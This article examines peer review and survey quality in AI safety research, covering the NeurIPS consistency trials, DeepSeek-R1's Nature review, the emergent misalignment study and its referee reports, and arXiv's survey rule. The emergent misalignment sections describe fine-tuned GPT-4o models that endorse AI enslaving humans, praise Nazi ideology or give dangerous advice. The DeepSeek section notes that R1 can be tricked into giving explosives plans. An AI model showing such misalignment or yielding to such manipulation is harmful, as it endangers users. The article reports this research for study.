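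## What peer review changes and what it misses

Outsiders can't rerun Anthropic's experiments on Claude, and journal and conference referees usually can't either. Referees read the paper, question the authors and advise an editor, but they seldom repeat the work. The value of peer review to a reader therefore depends on how well referees tell good papers from bad ones and how much they get authors to change.

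### One paper, two committees

In 2014 the chairs of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) revisits the data from that trial. By 2021 the conference had more than five times as many submissions as in 2014, and many researchers complained that reviewing had become a lottery. That year's chairs repeated the trial with more papers, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

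| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

Cortes and Lawrence report the 2014 disagreement rate as 25.0%, but 43 of 166 is 25.9%. The 2021 rate counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 26.6%, even closer to the 2014 figure. Decisions were already noisy in 2014, and the conference's growth had not made them noticeably noisier by 2021.

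In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that one committee rejected. Someone choosing between an accepted paper and a rejected one on the same subject therefore has some reason to read the accepted one first, but little reason to ignore the other. The well-known 2014 figure is less certain because it depends on only about 43 acceptances per committee. Cortes and Lawrence calculate that the share of accepted papers that would survive a second review could be from 38% to 62%.

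Many of the disagreements were close calls. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewers and recommend decisions, had marked papers that could move up or down. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted those near misses as agreement, the disagreement rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%. They also showed the chairs of disputed papers the other committee's reviews and asked for their opinion. In 48% of the answers, the chairs thought the paper could have gone either way. They stood by their own decision in 45% and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%.

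Cortes and Lawrence traced the noise in review scores to reviewers' personal opinions. They treated each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own view of that paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once leniency is removed, personal opinion accounts for about half of the remaining variance. Adding reviewers reduces this noise, but each extra reviewer reduces it by less.

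A newcomer can't avoid this problem by reading only the papers that a conference selects for talks or "spotlights". In the 2021 trial, the two committees selected 29 and 25 papers for these, and only three papers were on both lists. Committees consider broad interest as well as reviewers' scores when they choose these papers, and people disagree more about what is interesting than about what is acceptable.

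Reviewers can also agree and still be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree perfectly. With no independent record of which papers deserved acceptance, they compared reviewers' scores with later citations. They found no significant correlation among 414 accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among the 680 rejected papers they could trace (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. Citations measure influence rather than truth, so a reader can learn little from this comparison about which results would replicate.

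### Errors that referees miss

The 2021 trial gives limited evidence of how often a committee misses a serious mistake. The chairs rejected four papers that one committee had recommended, one of them as a spotlight, because of flaws they considered fatal. They conditionally accepted two more papers whose committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Area chairs also described disputes in which only one committee had noticed an incorrect proof, a faulty method or very similar earlier work. The trial could not detect mistakes that both committees missed.

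Reviewers could also flag a paper for a separate ethics review, which matters more than usual in AI safety. One set of committees flagged 23 of the duplicated papers, the other flagged 22, and three papers were on both lists.

The *BMJ* tested its own reviewers by inserting nine major and five minor errors into three reports of clinical trials. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the journal invited 607 reviewers, who found 2.6 of the nine major errors on average. *Keep calm and carry on*, a paper critical of peer review, gives a range of 2.58 to 3.0 across the three reports, each reviewed by 418 to 522 people. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of the reviewers found one major error or none.

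Journals and conferences use several reviewers, which helps. If three reviewers each found a random third of the nine errors, the chance that all three missed a particular one would be (2/3)³, or about 0.30, so together they would still miss two or three. Real reviewers would probably do worse, because they tend to overlook the same hard-to-see errors.

The numbers don't transfer directly to machine learning. Clinical trials follow a standard design with familiar weaknesses, and the *BMJ*'s reviewers knew what to look for. A machine learning reviewer may have to judge a new method, a new benchmark and a new baseline at once. On the 2021 NeurIPS review form, reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Those who chose 3, "fairly confident", also declared that "Math/other details were not carefully checked." Only those who chose 5 declared that they had checked these details carefully.

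Researchers have tried to make reviewers better at finding errors, mostly in medicine. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, covers 22 randomised trials, but only two of them used manuscripts with deliberate errors. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) tested adding a statistician to the reviewers and giving the reviewers a checklist, and found that adding a statistician improved reporting. Better reporting makes a mistake easier for later readers to find, but it doesn't correct the mistake. Reporting is also still incomplete after review. In 463 abstracts from five leading medical journals, average compliance with the standard checklist for clinical trials was 67%.

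Conferences now also face reviews written by language models and references that language models invented. Both NeurIPS trials took place before chatbots came into wide use, so their disagreement rates describe human committees and don't measure these problems. Using models as reviewers may not make verdicts more consistent either. *Variability among large language models* had models check published clinical trials against the same checklist, and their judgements differed. Counts of AI-written reviews or invented references depend on the software that flags them and can be wrong, as with İlter's "phantom" references, most of which were real papers.

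### DeepSeek-R1 between preprint and journal

A conference's acceptance rate doesn't show how review changes a text, and large studies of preprints don't show it well either. Lin and colleagues matched some preprints to published papers with different titles, but a new title doesn't show whether the conclusions changed. Two prominent papers from early 2025 can be examined more closely for such changes because both later appeared in *Nature*.

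DeepSeek released its R1 preprint in January 2025, and *Nature* published the reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), on 17 September. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek R1 is now a peer-reviewed AI model* described R1 as the first major language model to undergo formal peer review. DeepSeek also let outside scientists examine its models, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* called a rarity for an AI company. R1's weights were already public, so referees could do more with it than they could with Claude.

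Peer review mainly improved the documentation. In response to the referees, DeepSeek clarified what kinds of data it had trained the model on and said more about safety. The article now has an ethics statement, which warns that users can trick R1 into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability makes such plans more workable. A longer safety report in the supplement rates the safety of the model alone as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. The ethics statement adds that DeepSeek's risk control system raises the safety level to "a superior standard". That is the company's judgement of its own product, and it applies only where the system is running, so anyone who downloads the weights gets a model with moderate safety.

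Peer review prompted statements that outsiders can't easily check. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that documents released with the peer-reviewed article included a denial that R1's success depended on training with rivals' output. The same story put the cost of making R1 at $300,000. According to The Daily Star, the peer-reviewed article gives about $294,000 for R1 and roughly $6 million for the base model it was built on, so the $300,000 figure covers only about a twentieth of the total.

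DeepSeek also toned down language that describes the model as if it were a person, but plenty remains. The abstract of the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, included the phrases "remarkable reasoning capabilities" and "powerful and intriguing reasoning behaviors", which the *Nature* abstract omits. In the body, however, Guo and colleagues still describe an "aha moment" in training, when the model began to use the word "wait" much more often. They write that this let them witness "the power and beauty of RL" (reinforcement learning), and they take it as clear evidence of "self-evolution", though a rise in one word is thin support for that claim.

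The journal paper also attributes the steady growth in the model's answer length purely to the model's own adaptation. Six months earlier, Liu and colleagues had suggested that GRPO's lighter penalty on long wrong answers might explain part of the growth. A newcomer who took the journal's account as settled would miss an unresolved objection already on arXiv.

Peer review also missed a smaller error. Guo and colleagues write that the last stage of training improved R1's score on the test AlpacaEval 2.0 by 25% and on Arena-Hard by 17%. Their table shows rises from 62.1 to 87.6 and from 75.6 to 92.3, which are gains of about 25 and 17 points, or 41% and 22% in relative terms. The error does not affect the conclusion, but readers expect a journal to catch such mistakes.

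Critics found larger gaps. A commentary in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* argues that DeepSeek still says too little about its training data for others to reproduce the work, and that its safety tests were limited. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, by the same author, explains the motive for the commentary and asks what standard a company's model should meet when a journal publishes it as a scientific achievement. These objections concern what the referees let pass, and they don't show that R1's test scores are wrong.

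### Emergent misalignment: the experiment

The other paper is more central to AI safety, and *Nature* published the referees' reports with it. Jan Betley and colleagues posted the preprint in February 2025, and a version appeared in the ICML proceedings that year. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *Nature* on 14 January 2026.

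Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for ordinary help and the assistant replies with code that contains a security hole, without mentioning it. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new cases, but it also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. When asked harmless questions, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

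The researchers measured misalignment by asking the model eight open questions many times, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and a similar judge removed incoherent answers. The trained model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate rose to about 50% with GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model.

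The controls are the strongest part of the design. The effect didn't appear in a model trained on secure code, or in one trained on the same insecure code where the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. A "jailbroken" model, trained to comply with harmful requests, did so without becoming broadly malicious, whereas the insecure-code model usually still refused such requests. Betley and colleagues therefore hypothesize that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the code as well as its content.

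"Emergent Misalignment" reports the same effect with a different kind of data. The researchers had GPT-4o continue number sequences while instructed to be evil, which produced many numbers such as 666, and then trained a fresh copy on the numbers without the instruction. That model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions resembled the training data in format. A base model, trained only to predict text, became misaligned too, so post-training can't be the only cause.

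### Emergent misalignment: what the referees changed

*Peer Review File*, which *Nature* published with the article, covers two rounds of review. One referee recommended acceptance after the first revision. Another, who worked with a co-reviewer, still had "substantial reservations" at the end of the second round. A reader who sees only the journal's name would not know that the reviewers disagreed.

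| What the referees asked for | What Betley and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Controls for the number sequences | Ran two, with zero or near-zero misalignment |
| Tests at lower temperatures, where a model's answers vary less | Ran them; the effect persisted, with no clear pattern |
| Error bars explained in each caption | Added the explanations |
| A clearer line between misuse and misalignment | Rewrote the introduction |
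| A check of the GPT-4o judge against human raters | Ran no new study; cited their own manual checks and known failures |
| Fine-tuning on other subjects, such as medical advice | Cited follow-up work, with the editor's agreement |
| Tests of possible defences | Declined, and summarised other groups' results |
| Another name for the effect | Declined, and defended the name in a supplement |

The replies don't report any error in the original results. Review mainly led to more controls, clearer definitions and a clearer account of what the researchers were testing. The new controls for the number sequences matter most, because without them a sceptic could have suspected that training on any list of numbers had the same effect.

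The reserved referee's main scientific objection was that earlier work had already explained the finding. That work showed that a single direction in a model's activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so the referee was not surprised that narrow training could switch off refusal everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that they were studying something else, because their model gave harmful answers to harmless questions and usually still refused harmful ones. The jailbroken control supports their reply. The referee seems to have misread the paper on this point, and the editor published it despite the objection.

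The same referee made a stronger point about the size of the effect. The headline 20% comes from eight questions that the researchers had selected. They had also written 48 more questions and registered them before testing. The referee noted that on those, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The researchers replied by reporting much higher rates for GPT-4.1 and arguing that the exact rate matters less than the existence of the effect. That is fair for a discovery, but the abstract in *Nature* still emphasizes the highest figure. It names GPT-4o and a Qwen model, then reports misaligned responses "in as many as 50% of cases", although that figure is for GPT-4.1, which it doesn't mention.

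The article cites other groups' work instead of repeating it, and its evidence that the effect appears with bad medical, legal or financial advice comes largely from papers that were themselves preprints. A reader therefore can't assume that everything in a reviewed article has been peer reviewed.

One of those citations responds to the referee's question about what happens when only a small part of a training set is harmful, which is the realistic case for a company that fine-tunes a model. In the review file, the researchers cite Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who mixed harmful and harmless examples. With insecure code, misalignment appeared once 75% of the examples were bad, but with medical advice it appeared once 25% were. The published article gives only the 75% figure. Someone who used it to decide how carefully to screen training data would be overconfident, and would have to read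 the reviewers' correspondence to find the 25% figure.

A referee objected twice to the word "emergent". The referee thought it misused a term from the study of complex systems and gave the finding more weight than it deserved. Betley and colleagues first replied that too many later papers had used the name for them to change it, and then that machine learning researchers already had their own meaning for the word. The ICML paper was called *Emergent misalignment*. The *Nature* paper leaves the phrase out of its title but keeps it in the abstract.

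None of the referee reports describes a repeat of the experiment. The reserved referee praised the code but had not tried to run it, and in the second round the co-reviewer wrote that it "runs". By then, other groups working from the preprint had reproduced the effect with other models and kinds of data. Those repeats are better evidence that the effect is real than the paper's acceptance is, and they were possible because the researchers had released their data and code.

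Outside work has since qualified the result too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. They predicted part of this pattern from the model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before the narrow training began. If some questions bring out the effect much more than others, a rate averaged over eight of them depends heavily on which eight the researchers chose.

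## How well survey articles orient a newcomer

A reader who can't check every paper and its referees' letters will usually look for a survey article. A good one can save weeks of reading, but the research for it often ended months before the date on the title page, so its account of a method's standing may be out of date.

### Three surveys and their dates

Three long surveys suit different newcomers, and their authors handle dates differently.

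The neuroscientist would probably start with *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Sharkey and colleagues posted on arXiv on 27 January 2025. Its 29 authors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and other companies, universities and nonprofits. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and warns that the text may not match what any single author thinks. The paper covers the field's methods, their uses, and the social and policy questions around them. It is deliberately forward-looking and lists nine other recent reviews, seven of them from 2024. It describes no literature search and gives no closing date for its evidence, so readers have to work out that date from the references.

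*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, by Jiaming Ji, Tianyi Qiu, Boyuan Chen and colleagues, is broader. It groups research under four goals (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality) and separates training a model to behave as intended from checking afterwards whether it does. Ji and colleagues first posted it in October 2023 and have revised it since. An ACM journal published a version in October 2025, and the team also runs a website with newer material, so a newcomer can find several texts with similar names. The arXiv number still reflects the October 2023 posting, so she should check the version date to see how old the survey is.

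The *International AI Safety Report* suits the statistician in the ministry better. About 100 experts wrote it for governments under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and covers evidence up to 5 December 2024. Between those dates, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model that were well above earlier ones, and Bengio had to add a note about them at the front. The team then published two short updates, in October and November 2025, and a second full edition in February 2026.

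| Survey | First public | Later versions | Where the evidence ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Problems | January 2025 | Journal version, September 2025 | No date given |
| AI Alignment | October 2023 | Revisions on arXiv, ACM version in October 2025, website | Depends on the version |
| International AI Safety Report | January 2025 | Two updates in late 2025, second edition in February 2026 | 5 December 2024 for the first edition |

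Only the international report gives readers a clear cut-off date and a regular place to look for later work. It also has government support, and few volunteer teams could keep up its schedule.

### One passage in January and in September 2025

The two versions of *Open Problems* allow a closer test, because there were eight months in which to update its account of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The paper treats SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders as one family, which it calls sparse dictionary learning. The January 2025 version described this family as the most popular way to break a model's activity into parts without choosing the concepts beforehand, and then listed eight weaknesses.

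Some weaknesses of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) concern accuracy. When researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. In GPT-2 small, the same kind of replacement cut performance by 10% with an SAE trained on data for the task and by 40% with one trained on general text.

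Another weakness is that features with few activations don't always make sense to people. An SAE with more features may split "cats" into "Siamese", "Persian" and "Maine Coon". It may also learn a feature for words beginning with *e* that stays off for *elephant*, because a separate elephant feature already covers it. Someone who used the *e* feature to find words beginning with *e* would miss some without knowing it.

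The last weakness on the list proved the most important. Sharkey and colleagues wrote that, more often than not, no small set of features captures the concept a researcher needs for a practical task. They suggested that the model may not use the concept the way people do, the SAE may be too small, or its training data may have been too narrow. For example, SAEs trained on general text usually lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on conversations had them.

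The large tests of SAEs came out almost immediately after the first version. The table lists what happened between the two versions and whether the matching passage in Sharkey and colleagues' journal text covers it.

| 2025 | Event | In the September passage? |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | AxBench: simpler methods beat SAEs at finding and steering concepts | No |
| February | Kantamneni and colleagues' study of 113 datasets | No, only the team's forum post from November 2024 |
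| March | Google DeepMind's team gives SAE research lower priority | No |
| March | Anthropic's attribution graphs | Yes, in several places |
| July | Kamath and colleagues' work on attention | No |
| August | Toy model in which transcoders misrepresent a computation | No |

The July and August items probably came too late for a September issue, but the others did not. The journal text still calls sparse dictionary learning the most popular method, in the same words, and lists the eight weaknesses in the same order. The January text said it was hard to turn features that span several layers into a causal account. The authors now add that recent work has made progress, citing the attribution graphs. They also added a paragraph urging researchers to try very different approaches, such as taking apart a model's parameters instead of its activations.

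The most important citation is to the November 2024 post, whose encouraging results the same team later found didn't hold up against strong baselines. Sharkey and colleagues cite it for a feature that classified sentences in a standard language test more accurately than the test's official labels. A reader in September 2025 would find this early success but not the later negative study. Neel Nanda helped write the post, the study and the survey, so the omission wasn't for lack of knowledge. A text with 29 authors is slow to change, and they may have revised it mainly to answer the referees.

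The survey is more reliable than this comparison suggests. "Most popular" may well have been true in September, because a method can stay popular after its usefulness comes into doubt. The January list also predicted the negative results, so a careful reader would have been sceptical of SAEs before the tests appeared. But she wouldn't have learned from either version how those tests turned out.

The journal version is still the better one to read, because it has a summary table of the main methods and explains more clearly how they fit together. Its reference list has errors that peer review didn't fix. One entry contains a template's instruction to insert the current date, and another has raw bibliography code in the middle of an address. These errors are harmless, but they suggest that nobody read the list closely.

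### How fast surveys go out of date

In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, Kaveh Shojania and colleagues (2007) took 100 medical reviews from 1995 to 2005 and searched for later evidence that should have changed them. They counted a review as out of date if, for example, new trials changed whether a main result was statistically significant or changed the size of the effect by at least half. Important new information about a treatment's harms or the arrival of a better treatment also counted.

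A survival analysis, the method used to study how long patients live after an operation, found that the median review lasted 5.5 years before it needed an update. The method can include reviews that were still current when the study ended, without assuming when they would have gone out of date. However, 23% of reviews needed an update within two years, and 7% were already out of date on the day they appeared.

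No comparable study of AI surveys seems to exist, and one would be harder to do because AI surveys mostly describe methods and arguments, whereas a medical review usually produces a number that new trials can change. But 5.5 years is clearly too long for an AI survey to stay current. A survey from April 2021 would be that old now and would contain nothing on SAEs for language models, direct preference optimisation or GRPO.

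The history of interpretability gives a rough idea of how long a survey's advice on methods might last. A finding undercut the main promise of Anthropic's circuit analysis of small transformers after nine months. The same happened to SAEs for language models after a little over a year, and to attribution graphs after about five months. These few figures describe techniques rather than surveys, and they favour techniques that ran into trouble. But if a survey's advice on methods lasts about as long as the methods do, it may be out of date while the survey is still in review. *Open Problems* took eight months to get from arXiv to its journal.

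Different parts of a survey also age at different rates. The January text's explanation of superposition and of why single neurons are misleading needed no correction by September, and would need little now. Its list of leading methods has dated much more, since neither version could include natural language autoencoders or the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in 2026. Journal publication makes this aging harder to notice, because the journal's date replaces an earlier one and the text stops changing.

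### What surveys do with preprints

A survey of a fast-moving field can't easily leave out unreviewed papers, but it can label them. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (Brossier, Isenberg and colleagues, 2026) does this more carefully than most. The survey covers systems that let people work with charts and other graphics by talking to a language model. Brossier and colleagues followed PRISMA, a set of reporting guidelines from medicine, and published their search terms, their rules for including papers, and their data.

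The survey team searched arXiv and six databases of published work and found 353 records, or 240 papers after removing duplicates. At least two people assessed each paper, with a third in cases of doubt. The team kept 48 papers, including three of the 78 it had found on arXiv. The survey marks those three with a special symbol wherever it cites them.

A survival rate below 4% doesn't show that the other 75 preprints were bad. The search terms were broad, and the team says they brought in many papers on other subjects. The team also left out surveys, case studies and position papers on principle. It removed some preprints for poor quality, but doesn't count them separately in its account of the search.

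Brossier and colleagues included preprints because they feared that leaving them out would give an incomplete picture, since many landmark papers on language models may never go to peer review. They argue that a survey is worth writing even when the subject moves so fast, because it shortens the time researchers need to enter the field. This is a reasonable defence of a survey as an overview of the subject, but a weaker one for readers who want to know which system works best today.

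In their search, the arXiv website and arXiv's software interface also returned different results for the same query, so others may not be able to reproduce a search even if its date and exact terms are published.

*Open Problems*, by contrast, cites journal articles, preprints, forum posts and at least one forum comment in the same style, with a name and a year. "Kantamneni et al. (2024)" looks like a paper until the reader checks the reference list. Leaving out informal sources would have omitted much of the field, since many of the ideas first appeared in Anthropic's notes and on the forums. But a newcomer can't tell how much a claim has been checked without following each citation.

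The same reference list can help a newcomer find reviewed surveys. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, the journal that published *Open Problems*, gives some of its articles a "Survey Certification". Those on the list include Leonard Bereska and Stratis Gavves's 2024 review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety and a 2023 review by Stephen Casper and colleagues on the limits of training with human feedback. Both predate the 2025 tests of SAEs and the spread of GRPO, so they describe problems reliably but are poor guides to current practice.

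### arXiv's rule on surveys

Writing a survey used to take enough work to discourage people who didn't know the subject, but a language model can now produce something that looks like one in an afternoon. On 31 October 2025, in *Attention Authors*, arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider surveys and position papers (papers that argue for a view) only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Authors have to supply proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reported that arXiv will probably reject a paper without it.

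arXiv gave the growth in submissions as its reason. According to a passage that HKUST Library quotes, every section has seen a major increase, but computer science has seen the sharpest. arXiv blamed language models for making papers easy to write, above all papers that present no new results. It also complained, 404 Media reported, that many of the surveys were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Its volunteer moderators can spot a missing reference list in seconds, but they would have to know the subject to see that a fluent survey has nothing to say about it.

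The rule is narrower than early reports suggested. 404 Media corrected the first version of its story, which gave the impression that arXiv had stopped accepting any computer science paper still under review. arXiv accepts ordinary research papers as before.

arXiv's year-long suspension for unchecked AI output catches only careless authors. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, justified it by saying that after clear evidence of such output, "we can't trust anything in the paper", as 404 Media reported in May 2026. The survey rule also stops careful authors until a journal or conference has accepted their work.

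The rule's main drawback for a newcomer is delay. If it had applied in January 2025, arXiv would not have posted *Open Problems* until a journal accepted it, which could have taken most of the eight months before publication. The paper's list of weaknesses in SAEs would then have come out after the tests that confirmed them. Apollo Research could have put the text on its own website, but that copy would have lacked arXiv's permanent identifier and version history.

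The Stanford Digital Repository now invites the university's computer scientists to deposit surveys and position papers that arXiv won't accept before review, and offers each paper a DOI immediately so that it can be cited. Independent researchers have no such repository. The surveys are also harder to find there than on arXiv, where newcomers look, because they may not know that a university library holds them.

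The rule also doesn't remove the reason people write empty surveys. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, an academic commenting on the later suspensions pointed out that in computer science, a complete paper on arXiv can now confer status by itself. Authors who want a longer publication list can still send the same survey to an undemanding conference, or add a small experiment and present it as a research paper.

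The effect so far is hard to measure because arXiv counts papers by subject and doesn't publish a monthly count of surveys. Computer science submissions were still higher in January 2026 than a year earlier, but surveys may be too small a share of the total for their absence to show.

### When to trust an AI summary

Many newcomers will skip the survey and ask a language model to summarise the literature. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when this works. Kuhle wrote it in October and has so far posted it only as a preprint. It uses no data, so its value lies in making the assumptions explicit.

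He begins with readers who have too little time. Each author has a reputation ρ, the probability that her paper is right. A reader can ignore a paper, trust it, or check it at a cost c. Using a correct result is worth V, and using a wrong one does damage D. Ignoring the paper pays nothing, and the other choices pay

trust: ρV − (1 − ρ)D

check: ρV − c

Checking a paper is better than ignoring it when the author's reputation ρ is above c ÷ V, and better than trusting it when ρ is below 1 − c ÷ D. Suppose V is 1 and D is 2. If the cost of checking, c, is 0.3, readers check authors with reputations between 0.30 and 0.85. If more papers compete for readers' time and c rises to 0.6, they check only those between 0.60 and 0.70. When c reaches two thirds, the range disappears, and readers trust everyone with a reputation above two thirds and ignore everyone below it. Kuhle supports the idea with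 an experiment on referees, who recommended rejecting a paper 23% of the time when it carried only a Nobel laureate's name, 48% when it was anonymous, and 65% when it carried only the name of his junior co-author.

A newcomer who reads whatever Anthropic publishes and skips unknown authors is already close to that end point. Kuhle adds that the process can reverse. If AI reduces the effort of checking faster than it reduces the effort of writing, readers can check more authors at both ends of the scale.

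An AI summary seems useful to a newcomer because it takes the same effort to read however many papers it covers. Kuhle considers a question with two possible answers and a large number of papers on it. A share s of the papers repeat one AI system's answer, so they are all wrong if the AI is wrong. The remaining papers are written independently, and each is right with probability q, which is above one half. The summary reports the majority view.

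If the AI is right, so is the majority. If it is wrong, only the careful papers can outvote it, and the share of all papers with the correct answer is (1 − s) × q. That is more than half as long as

s < 1 − 1 ÷ (2q)

With q = 0.8, the limit is 1 − 1 ÷ 1.6, or 0.375. Below this limit, the summary of a large literature is always right, so it is more reliable than any single paper. Above it, the summary is only as reliable as the AI, and when the AI is wrong, everyone who asks gets the same wrong answer.

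Kuhle then also makes the AI the referee. It accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer, but has only probability r of accepting one that disagrees. The limit becomes 1 − 1 ÷ (q(1 + r)). The table gives an example with 1,000 papers and q = 0.8 when the AI is wrong.

| Papers repeating the AI | Review by the AI | Correct papers counted | Wrong papers counted | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
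| 200 | None | 640 | 360 | Right |
| 400 | None | 480 | 520 | Wrong |
| 100 | Half of dissenting papers pass | 360 | 280 | Right |
| 200 | Half of dissenting papers pass | 320 | 360 | Wrong |
| 0 | A fifth of dissenting papers pass | 160 | 200 | Wrong |

In the last row nobody copied the AI, and 800 of the 1,000 papers were correct. The referee removed 640 of them because they disagreed with it. For q = 0.8 this happens whenever r is below 0.25.

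Easier writing also pushes the literature towards the limit, because authors who copy the AI skip independent work, so their output rises more. Suppose a fifth of authors copy it, and independent work takes one unit of effort per paper. If writing also takes one unit, 33% of papers are copied under Kuhle's formula. If writing takes half a unit, the share rises to 43%, which is over the limit, even though the same fifth of authors copy.

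His remedy is a server that posts papers without refereeing them, and a summary that covers everything posted there. This is equivalent to r = 1, so it restores the limit of 37.5% but can't raise it. The limit rises if copied papers can be identified and given less weight in the summary. If 60% of papers repeat the AI, each of those must have less than 0.4 times the weight of a careful paper. The limit also rises if authors follow the AI only part of the time.

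Kuhle applies this argument to arXiv's rule on surveys, and says the rule brings the filter of peer review into a place that was supposed to be free of it. That overstates the rule's effect, because the papers that can correct a wrong consensus in his model are original research, which arXiv still posts without peer review. The rule does affect position papers, which researchers often use to argue against a prevailing view. Peng and colleagues' defence of SAEs as tools of discovery was a position paper, and a new one like it would now need a journal's or conference's approval before arXiv would post it.

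The argument also depends on which papers reviewers reject. In the NeurIPS trials, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If such rejections are mostly random, they remove right and wrong papers in equal proportion and leave the majority view unchanged. Review distorts a summary only when reviewers are harder on papers that contradict their beliefs. Kuhle cites evidence that novel research meets resistance, but nobody has measured the equivalent of r for AI safety.

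His assumption that careful papers make independent mistakes is less realistic than the rest. He worries about errors shared through AI, and an evaluation he cites of more than 350 language models gives this some support. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. But researchers also share errors without AI. Many SAE papers from 2023 and 2024 relied on the same unreliable measures of success, so anyone who had counted papers in January 2025 would probably have concluded that SAEs worked well.

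A newcomer would do better to ask a language model for the strongest papers against the prevailing view, with their dates, than for the majority opinion. She can then read one or two of them. In April 2025 that question should have led her to the study of 113 datasets and to Google DeepMind's blog post, neither of which would have appeared in the best survey of the field that autumn.

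## Trials of faster review and open commentary

A language model can only point a newcomer to criticism that someone has written down. Several groups are trying to get experts to write more criticism, and to write it sooner, without slowing the release of papers online. Most of these trials are new and have no comparison group, so they are better evidence of what researchers will agree to do than of whether readers get more reliable papers.

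### Why the Alignment Journal's founders wanted a new venue

The main trial in AI safety is the Alignment Journal, which the researchers Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced in 2026. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. The founders criticised every existing outlet for this work. They said traditional journals are slow and expensive, and have editors who often don't know the alignment literature. In their view, machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in what models can do, and their rushed reviewers have little reason to be thorough. Workshops filter papers poorly and don't give authors a formal publication. Preprints and forum posts come out immediately, but the founders said only the most popular ones get a close reading from experts.

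The journal's founders chose a journal over a conference mainly so that authors wouldn't have to wait for a yearly deadline. They also wanted reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, whereas conferences often draw reviewers from the people who submit papers. They hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, compared with three or four months for a decision at a large conference.

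Editors of the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) describe similar problems with reviewing all papers at once for a yearly conference, as the journal did until this year. They say this matched reviewers to papers by availability and not necessarily by expertise, and that the common decision date left too little time for some papers. On 29 October, they began accepting submissions year-round. Authors whose papers pass review by a set date, probably around May 2027, will present them at the next conference, so they can get a more careful review without giving up a conference audience.

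### Paying reviewers

The Alignment Journal's founders think good reviews are scarce because reviewers get so little for them. They proposed paying roughly $500 to $2,000 a review and published a possible scale. A reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 for each page of the paper, and double that if the review was excellent. Each week the review arrived ahead of a four-week deadline would add $100, and writing the public abstract would add $300. The table applies this scale to papers of three lengths.

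| Review | 10 pages | 20 pages | 40 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, at the deadline | $300 | $500 | $900 |
| Ordinary, after one week | $600 | $800 | $1,200 |
| Excellent, at the deadline | $600 | $1,000 | $1,800 |
| Excellent, after one week, with the public abstract | $1,200 | $1,600 | $2,400 |

For a ten-page paper, a reviewer would earn as much by sending an ordinary review three weeks early as by writing an excellent one. The pay scale rewards quality more clearly on longer papers. The founders call the scale a starting point and say they will change or drop the payments if these have bad effects.

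They consider an average of $3,000 a paper reasonable, which would pay for three excellent reviews of a 20-page paper at the deadline. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. But the journal also has to pay for reviews of papers it rejects, so if the $3,000 covers each paper reviewed and the editors accept half, reviews will cost $6,000 per published article.

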